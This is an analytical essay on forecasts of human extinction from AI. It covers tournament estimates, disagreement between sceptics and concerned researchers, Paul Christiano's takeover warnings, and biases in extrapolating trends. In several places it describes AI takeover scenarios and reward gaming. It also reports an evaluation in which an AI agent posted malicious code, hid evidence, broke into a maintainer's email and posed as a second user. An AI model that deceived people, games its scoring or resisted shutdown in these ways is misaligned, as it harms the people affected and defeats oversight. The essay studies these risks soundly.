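The record of human survival is some evidence of how hard people are to kill. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond. These are reasons to expect survivors of many possible disasters, but they are weaker if the danger can also learn and respond.

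### A capability trend needs a causal claim

Trends in AI capabilities can't by themselves give a probability of human extinction. Extrapolating METR's time horizon to 2030 or later predicts only the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. A forecaster has to add a claim about what capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote such a claim down as a chain of steps leading to a disaster by 2070. Hadshar lists the probabilities he gave, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

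1. Developers will be able to build, and afford, AI systems that make and carry out plans at an advanced level (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, such as $1 trillion worth (65%).

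Multiplying these gives about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at 5%, which implies a further chance of about 37% that the damage would go that far. The rapid progress since then mostly affects the first step. Raising its probability from 65% to 100%, with the others unchanged, increases the total from 5% to 7.7%.

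Other estimates differ far more. Hadshar collected several estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, including Toby Ord's of 10% and Fodor's of 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times lower. Unless Fodor thinks advanced AI is almost impossible, most of that gap must come from disagreement about what would happen after someone builds it.

### The tournament's estimates

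The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives the medians of 88 superforecasters and about 30 domain experts on AI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
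| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38%, is about 90 times their estimate for natural causes (0.0043%) and five times their estimate for nuclear weapons (0.074%), so they did not simply project humanity's past survival forward. Their medians also imply that the yearly risk from AI will be more than 500 times higher after 2050 than before 2030. The experts' medians imply that the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, at about 0.05%, and slightly lower afterwards. Differences between medians are only a rough guide to what any one person believed, but neither group's medians fit a constant base rate.

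In their written rationales, the teams argued first about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Doubters thought current methods might need a fundamental breakthrough, and noted that AI enthusiasts had a record of predicting too much too soon. Others replied that recent progress had beaten expert predictions. Progress since then has fit the second view better, at least on benchmarks.

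Many of the arguments against extinction concerned logistics. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt them down. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which would also pose no threat to the system. Forecasters also expected the world's armed forces to resist, thought AI might find more resources in space than on Earth, and doubted that anyone would give it control of critical systems.

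On the other side, forecasters mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear war, tiny self-replicating machines and attacks on supply chains. An AI system might act against people to prevent a shutdown, or kill them as a side effect, for instance by cooling the planet to make computers run better or by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. People might hand critical systems over to AI because it ran them more efficiently. One team added that a single careless actor would be enough.

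The logistical arguments are good reasons to rate extinction as less likely than catastrophe, and both groups did. The superforecasters' extinction figure is 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the experts' is 25%. These shares are similar, so the difficulty of reaching remote villages can't explain much of the disagreement between the groups. The experts thought a catastrophe of any kind was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

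### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

A low risk estimate can mean that advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon or that it is unlikely to kill everyone. The survey after the tournament helps separate the two by asking people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI had arrived by 2070. The table compares each group with itself, using nearly the same people in each row (78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts), so the starting figures differ from the medians for the whole tournament.

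| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, with AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, with transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, with AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, with transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

When respondents assumed AGI, the superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold and the experts' threefold. The two groups therefore disagree partly about timing, but the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'. When respondents assumed transformative AI instead, the gap shrank to a factor of three, mostly because the experts' estimate rose less. With so few experts, this difference may be due to chance.

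The superforecasters had given AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. If the risk of extinction given AGI is 1%, that scenario contributes 0.13 percentage points, more than half of their 0.225% estimate. A superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming by 2070, perhaps because of METR's recent measurements, could consistently raise the estimate to 1% but no further. The 99% chance of avoiding extinction reflects a belief about what happens after AGI arrives.

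### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study in April and May 2023 to find out why the XPT's two sides had not converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants, including nine superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the initial gap is not a finding.

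Participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they tried to summarise each other's views.

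| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

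At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public were paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the gap. Disagreement about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors is probably not the main cause either, because the groups also disagreed widely about how likely it was that 60% of humanity would die.

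The two groups agreed on how likely powerful AI was, which the study defined as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI implies that the sceptics saw about a 1 in 750 chance of such AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group saw a chance of more than 1 in 5.

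The groups did disagree about how soon powerful AI would lead to AI that dominates the world. The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, as driving did long after the first self-driving cars. They thought physical abilities would lag behind mental ones, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely. Three of the 11 answered that AI would never displace humans. But the dates of 2045 and 2450 are hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "displacing" humans would include people following the advice of AI that really served their interests, or people gradually merging with machines. Some participants did not consider displacement a bad outcome.

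The two groups made similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy in that time. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of this happening before 2100, and the sceptics gave 7.6%.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. The best question they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and the concerned group 25%. But the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

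Growth above 15% would not bring their forecasts closer either, because the participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Two participants in the concerned group, under the aliases Vincent and Stella, made opposite forecasts because they held different causal models. Vincent would put the risk at 60% with such growth and 14% without, since explosive growth would show that AI had become very powerful. Stella would put it at 1% with such growth and 20% without, since the question counted only production under human control and so implied that people had learned to control AI.

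### Slow change and smarter species

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups started from different general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

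Both groups assumed that a past regularity would persist, but they chose different ones. If societies keep changing at the same speed, the risk by 2100 is low, but if the relation between more and less intelligent species stays the same, the risk is high as soon as AI is much more capable than people. Assuming that the regime persists therefore helps only after someone has chosen the regime. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics found it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned group found it extraordinary that the species would survive next to something much smarter.

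The choice also affects the arithmetic. Several sceptics reasoned that extinction requires a long chain of things to go wrong. If there are five steps and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Members of the concerned group reasoned that survival requires a long chain of things to go right. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance, the probability of survival is 0.9^5, or 59%, and the risk is 41%. Both calculations are valid, and no single step in either looks unreasonable. The results differ mostly because they start from different assumptions about what happens by default.

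We can still ask how well each regularity describes the past, and whether its causes would operate with advanced AI.

### Does the world change slowly?

The sceptics' regularity has a good record for the adoption of technology, such as electric motors in factories. One sceptic, Blake, also listed dangers that turned out to be less serious than people feared, including mass starvation from overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug.

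But a list of failed warnings is partly a product of selection, as the survival record is, since nobody would be left to look back on a warning of human extinction that came true. Y2K is also a doubtful example of a false alarm, because programmers spent years fixing the faulty code. It is better evidence that people respond to warnings than that the dangers are imaginary.

The sceptics' forecast also relies heavily on slowness. They expected powerful AI by 2100, so much of the delay must fall in the 350 years between then and 2450. The technologies they mentioned, such as self-driving cars and virtual reality, were late by years or decades. A delay of centuries would be far longer, and would be especially surprising if AI could do most of the work of adopting AI.

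The pace of change has not been constant either. World growth has accelerated over the long run, and a forecaster in 1700 who assumed that change would remain as slow as before would have been badly wrong about the next two centuries. The regularity that sceptics rely on is therefore a stronger guide to the next few years than to 2100, the date in question.

### Do smarter species wipe out others?

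Humans have driven many species to extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that *Homo sapiens* was likely responsible for the disappearance of some other human species. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued more generally that there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones.

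Most mammal species have nevertheless survived alongside humans, and raccoons, rats and cockroaches do well. One member of the concerned group lowered their estimate during the project after learning more about how often species had died out after humans appeared. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a large population, a wide habitat and a varied diet all lower the risk of extinction, while large bodies and long generations sometimes raise it. Humans have all five traits, so these traits alone don't show whether the risk to humans is high or low.

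The causes of past extinctions may not apply to AI. People hunted large animals for food and took their land for farms, whereas AI needs neither. The concerned group replied that almost any goal requires energy and materials, so AI systems with very different aims could compete with people for the same resources. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is plausible, but it is a theoretical argument about AI and does not follow from the history of mammals. The sceptics wanted to see AI systems behave this way before giving the argument much weight.

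An even greater difference from the mammoths' case is that humans design the AI systems that might threaten them. Developers choose what these systems learn from, test them before release and can switch them off. Some sceptics expected AI to absorb human values from human data, and one expected early attempts at deception to fail because people would notice them. Human control over how AI is built is a good reason to put the risk well below what the species record suggests. But how much it lowers the risk depends on whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, and the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example of a system that did not.

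Even if the comparison with other species is accepted, it supports a loss of control more than it supports extinction. Chimpanzees still exist, but people decide how much forest they have. During the project, one concerned participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive. A forecaster who relies on the fate of other species should do something similar. Many large mammals also disappeared over thousands of years, which gives no reason to expect human extinction by 2100 in particular.

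### Will people adapt in time?

The sceptics also assumed that society would keep responding to danger. They expected governments to regulate, companies to add safeguards, and misbehaving machines to attract attention. Some pointed out that a warning can prevent what it predicts, because the more people worry about AI, the more they do about it. Lucas made a similar objection to economic forecasts. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates because of new government interest were accepting part of this argument.

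The concerned group replied that rules usually follow an accident, that the world's efforts on nuclear weapons and climate change have been inadequate, and that competition rewards the less cautious. There are examples to support both sides. Societies have adapted best to dangers such as fires and plane crashes, which cause small disasters before large ones, because engineers can study each accident and fix its cause. That record is a reasonable guide if AI causes limited harm for years before it could threaten everyone, but people may not get the chance to learn from smaller accidents if AI becomes very capable within months or conceals what it can do.

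The sceptics' median forecast gave only a 3% chance that countries would agree on and enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months by 2030. They evidently thought weaker measures would be enough.

### Paul Christiano's warning

The 2023 estimates came before most of the progress in METR's measurements. Paul Christiano gave a far more urgent forecast in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center, recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the lecture, which began with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano considers such a takeover "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

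He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions, with a person who tried to stop them being as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. His forecast therefore can't replace the XPT's 3%. To get a risk of extinction from it, we would also need the probability that a takeover kills almost everyone.

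In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence would have at least a 30% chance of leading to one. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

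Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to METR's findings about Anthropic. This is evidence about capability, and Christiano connects capability to harm with a causal argument about training. According to Field, he argues that developers reward a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as rewarding it for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. If developers keep training this way, more capable models will get better at gaming the scoring, and people will find it harder to notice when they do.

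Christiano's example comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a maintainer of the software blocked it, the agent hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second identity to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable.

This is better evidence about AI than the fate of the mammoths, because it concerns actual AI systems and how people build them. It also partly answers the sceptics' request for demonstrations. But it shows a model deceiving people to complete an assigned task, and evaluators discovered the deception. It is still an extrapolation to say that the same tendency would lead much stronger systems to seize control, or that they would succeed. Better scoring may remove much of the problem for a while. In Patel's summary, Christiano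 expects this to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

Demonstrations like this might not have changed many minds in 2023. One question in the adversarial collaboration was about a clear example of power-seeking by 2030 in which a leading model proved able to deceive human experts for a sustained period. Blake, the median sceptic on this question, would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.20% to 0.22%. Zoe, the median concerned participant, would have lowered theirs from 21% to 18%.

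Christiano's timetable also directly challenges the argument from adaptation. He told Patel that AI companies could not protect their models and methods well enough to slow down safely, since a rival could steal them and race ahead. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to 12. Even a prompt response could come too late if superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, though the same response would be early if superintelligence is decades away.

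The next few years will test the forecast only weakly. If Christiano is right about the 10%, a year without a takeover still has a 90% chance, compared with nearly 100% if the sceptics are right. After such a year, someone who initially found the two views equally credible should give Christiano's about a 47% chance of being right. Three years of full-speed development without a takeover would lower that to about 33%. A slowdown would make his coin-flip estimate untestable, because it assumes that companies continue as fast as they can.

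## Which assumption each group of forecasters makes

Superforecasters and AI-risk analysts both changed their assumption from one question to the next, so two summaries of how they differ don't fit the forecasts well. People often say that superforecasters expect the status quo to persist while AI-risk analysts extend trends. The critic who imagined robots turning asteroids into solar panels said instead that superforecasters rely on historical trends, while people in AI safety reason from what is physically possible.

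| Forecast | What the numbers imply | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on the cost of the largest training run | Heavily damped trend | Present costs times a small factor; limits on budgets and data |
| Superforecasters on training efficiency | Exponential trend, slightly slowed | Split between extrapolation and stagnation |
| Superforecasters on energy use doubling in a year | Close to level persistence | Low base rates; power plants are hard to build |
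| Superforecasters on extinction from AI | A yearly risk that rises steeply after 2030 | Killing everyone is hard; societies change slowly and respond to danger |
| AI Digest respondents on revenue | Exponential trend | Last known revenue times a growth factor |
| Cotra on training costs after 2025 | Growth that slows | What companies would pay for transformative AI |
| *AI 2027* on time horizons | Often faster than exponential | Very long tasks need few extra skills; AI speeds up research |
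| Carlsmith on catastrophe | No trend | A chain of causes, each with a probability |

The superforecasters almost never assumed that a level would stay exactly the same. They expected direct air capture of carbon dioxide to grow about 32-fold in two years, far more than it did. When a quantity had been growing, they usually expected the growth to continue and then slow, sometimes slightly and sometimes almost to zero. They came closest to assuming no change on events without a precedent. Their median date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, ten years too late.

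AI-risk analysts extended trends mainly for inputs, such as computation, and abilities, such as time horizons. They had no data series for danger, so they made causal arguments instead.

Forecasters' written reasons are an unreliable guide to their numerical forecasts. Several XPT teams thought progress in training efficiency might stagnate, but the superforecasters' median forecast was that it would continue at nearly its previous pace. Each team wrote one summary for all its members, and the median also includes people who argued little or not at all.

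### Extending a series by eye

The low forecasts may partly come from an unintentional habit of flattening trends. In *Intuitive Time-Series Extrapolation* (Eggleton, 1982) and *Factors Affecting Judgmental Forecasts and Confidence Intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989), people extended series of business figures by judgement alone. Their forecasts tended to be below the trend line for rising series and above it for falling ones.

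Damping trends could be a mistake or a sensible response to experience, since many business trends do fade. Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested this in *Trend Damping*. People in their experiments damped some trends, but forecast too much change when a trend was shallow or already slowing. If they had simply started from the last figure and adjusted too little, they would have damped every trend. Both effects appeared even when each person saw only one series, so people were not averaging over the trends in the experiment. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect the kinds of trend they usually meet outside the laboratory. Such expectations would work well on the erratic series of the M competition and badly on spending that triples every year.

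Exponential growth produces much larger errors. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people exponential series as numbers or graphs and asked them to continue each one intuitively. Often, two-thirds of the answers were less than 10% of the correct value. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the latest gain of 93 gets only 613, less than 3% of that. Explaining exponential growth to the participants did not improve their answers, and people who dealt with growth processes in daily life did no better.

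Using a calculator avoids this error, and many AI forecasters used one. An XPT team compounded 72% a year to project training efficiency, and AI Digest's respondents multiplied revenue by a growth factor. They still had to choose the rate, and the habit of damping may have affected that choice. The experiments may help explain why both XPT groups underestimated AI test scores. But experts have the same habits as everyone else, so the experiments don't explain why the superforecasters' forecasts were further off than the experts'.

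### Other reasons for low forecasts

Some superforecasters knew little about AI in 2022. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, wrote that many of the others suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One of them thought it a mystery how an AI could understand causality, and McCluskey persuaded that person by pointing to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, but he couldn't get most of them to look closely enough. Those who suspected hype were also assuming persistence, because they expected the relation between what AI enthusiasts promise and what they deliver to stay the same. That relation had been a fairly good guide for decades.

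Forecasters with more interest in AI have given earlier dates. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%. The earlier dates may reflect what these forecasters had learned about AI, or people who expect AGI soon may take more interest in AI.

Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for low estimates of danger. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration studied the subject for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their estimates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) found that the AI experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety research. Of the 111 people surveyed, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". But this link could exist because worry leads people to read about safety. Only 10% of those contacted replied, and most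 of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

Field also found that opinions fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may come to protect itself. The first group expects AI to follow the pattern of past machines, the second expects it to follow the pattern of past species, and knowing more terminology does not settle which is right.

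Superforecasters may also have deferred to one another. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. For long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The two groups predicted the experts equally well, and the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This is some indirect evidence of deference, but people who share a method would also predict one another well without copying.

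Reciprocal scoring probably did not push forecasts down directly. Participants were scored on how well they predicted others' forecasts, so they had no obvious financial reason to move their own forecasts towards the group. The scores mattered more afterwards, when readers used them to decide whom to trust. AI experts with scores in the top fifth put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, while the median for all AI experts was 12%.

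In other cases, the forecasters deliberately damped a trend because they could name something they expected to stop it. For example, they forecast low training costs because they expected budgets to limit spending. That expectation could explain much of the error, even if neither ignorance of AI nor perceptual habit contributed.

### Reasons for high forecasts

The XPT recruited experts through existential-risk organisations, so people who already feared AI were more likely to be in its expert sample. According to the tournament's full report, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers.

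But high estimates also occur outside these networks. In the AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published at a major machine-learning conference, which Field cites, about 40% of respondents gave AI progress more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results. That survey has a selection problem too, since worried researchers may be more willing to answer, and the 2022 round had a response rate of only 17%.

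Participants may also have stayed close to numbers they had seen. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Such anchors can have a large effect. When the researchers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, in another that used different examples and asked for odds. But the superforecasters had the same background material as the experts, and their median for extinction was 0.38%, so an anchor would explain the gap between the groups only if the experts were more easily influenced by it.

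Long arguments can produce an anchor of their own. One XPT participant suspected that chains like Carlsmith's tend to give about 5% whatever the subject, because people who can't picture a step clearly choose a probability not far from one half. The arithmetic supports the suspicion. Carlsmith's argument has six steps in all, because two more lead from great damage to an existential catastrophe. The six probabilities have a geometric mean of about 61%, and

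0.61^6 ≈ 0.05

With three such steps the answer would be 23%, and with ten it would be 0.7%. The result depends heavily on how finely the argument is divided, so it contains less information about AI than the argument's length suggests. This doesn't show that 5% is too high, since someone could split the argument differently and get a higher figure.

### Matt Clancy's case for the superforecasters

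In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, studied whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics. He needed to decide which XPT group to believe. He estimated that the domain experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk from engineered pandemics 143 times as high as the superforecasters' did. He put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about three in four, and gave three reasons.

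Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy argues that people who can predict their opponents' forecasts probably understand the arguments better.

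But this pattern could appear even if nobody understood anything better. Suppose people assume that others think somewhat as they do, and each person guesses the group's median forecast, which is actually 1%. Someone who believes 20% might guess 10%, an error of nine percentage points. Someone who believes 0.01% might guess 0.5%, an error of half a point. If the scoring measures errors in percentage points, the second person does far better only because low probabilities are close together.

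Clancy's second reason is that the participants who worried most about AI also worried more about other catastrophes. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. Opinions about AI should have little to do with asteroids, so Clancy suspects a general bias. He thinks it more likely that pessimists become experts on catastrophe than that optimists succeed in forecasting tournaments, and overoptimistic superforecasters also find out when they are wrong.

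If pessimism adds 0.13 percentage points to every forecast, it barely affects an estimate of 3%, but if it multiplies every forecast by 14, it could account for the whole gap between the two groups on extinction from AI. Tournaments can also favour optimists more than Clancy allows, since forecasts of 0% usually score well on rare events, and it may take many years for such an event to happen and lower those scores.

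The third reason is the experts' record. Clancy cites a 2023 survey in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Their central forecasts were equally good, but the superforecasters gave better ranges. He also cites a 2014 report in which specialists estimated the chance that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4. There was apparently one attack. If attacks occur independently, the chance of exactly one is 36% under the low estimates, 18% under the middle ones and 2% under the high ones. A single attack is therefore strong evidence against the high estimates, but favours the low estimates over the middle ones by only two to one.

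Clancy's odds concern biology. On the four AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the experts assigned about 2.5 times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters did. A reader who applied three-to-one odds to AI and treated those four results as a single test would lower the odds to about 1.2 to one. Even that change may be too large, because short-run accuracy in the XPT was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

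### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts are different people from those in the XPT, and the organisers chose them for the kind of prominence that leads governments to consult them.

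In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Both groups were more cautious than the heads of AI companies.

The experts' forecasts follow damped trends. Their median forecast had AI's share of US electricity rising from 1% to 7% by 2030 and then to 12% by 2040. Sevenfold growth every five years would have taken the share to 343% by 2040, so growth had to slow, though it could have stopped much earlier or later.

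Like the XPT's efficiency forecasters, the panel started from an outdated figure. The median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030, nine times the 2% share that panelists were given in the survey. A newer version of the underlying study estimated the share at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Ninefold growth from that midpoint would give 37%.

The experts also underestimated progress on a hard programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. It solved five of only 15 problems, so the jump in score may overstate its improvement.

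In 2026, the superforecasters began to give earlier dates than the experts on some questions. The table collects medians from four surveys.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 (late 2025) | 86 GW | 92 GW | 83 GW |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench (February 2026) | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (April–May 2026) | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
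| 80% time horizon reaches eight hours (April–May 2026) | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100bn of damage by 2050 (May–June 2026) | 70% | 62% | 35% |

The same people make two assumptions in their time-horizon forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. Doubling every seven months, METR's original rate, would bring the time horizon to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, almost exactly the median forecast of both experts and superforecasters. Doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours. The medians for 2026 therefore match the assumption that the trend continues at METR's original rate.

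For later years, the same groups forecast slower growth. The superforecasters' medians rise from 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months. The experts' dates imply 29 to 39 months. These medians come from separate questions, so they may not match any one person's forecast, but few panelists can have expected the seven-month doubling time to last.

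On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's November estimate put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week. If the 80% horizon were still a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would be seven to ten hours, but the gap between the two measures widened in 2026.

### When AI will match the best forecasters

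The superforecasters' date of 2028 for ForecastBench led to a dispute about what they meant. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary in February called them the group "most bullish" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the summary left out a qualification in the full report, which was that many respondents thought AI would pass the test early because of how the test works.

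They objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024 and that the AI systems have since answered different questions, so comparing the two sets of scores requires a statistical adjustment. They also objected that many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to records helps more than judgement, and that developers enter many systems, one of which may pass by luck. If each of 20 independent systems had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

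Good Judgment is right that an early date for passing a test does not imply confidence in what the test measures. The date is still a forecast, though, and it was more cautious than the linear extrapolation published in October 2025, which pointed to late 2026.

In July 2026, the best AI systems were already statistically level with the superforecasters' score, though none was clearly ahead overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally forecast in teams and revise as news arrives. It also noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was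 shown, so some AI systems may mostly repeat human traders' views. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

A competition with current human forecasts gives similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is indistinguishable from a tie, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

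Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had suspected the models were unsuited to such questions, but now thinks they are close to competing with the best people. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

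### Have the superforecasters' assumptions moved?

Experts and superforecasters have changed their expectations about the speed of AI. In the LEAP survey, 264 of them rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half in nine months.

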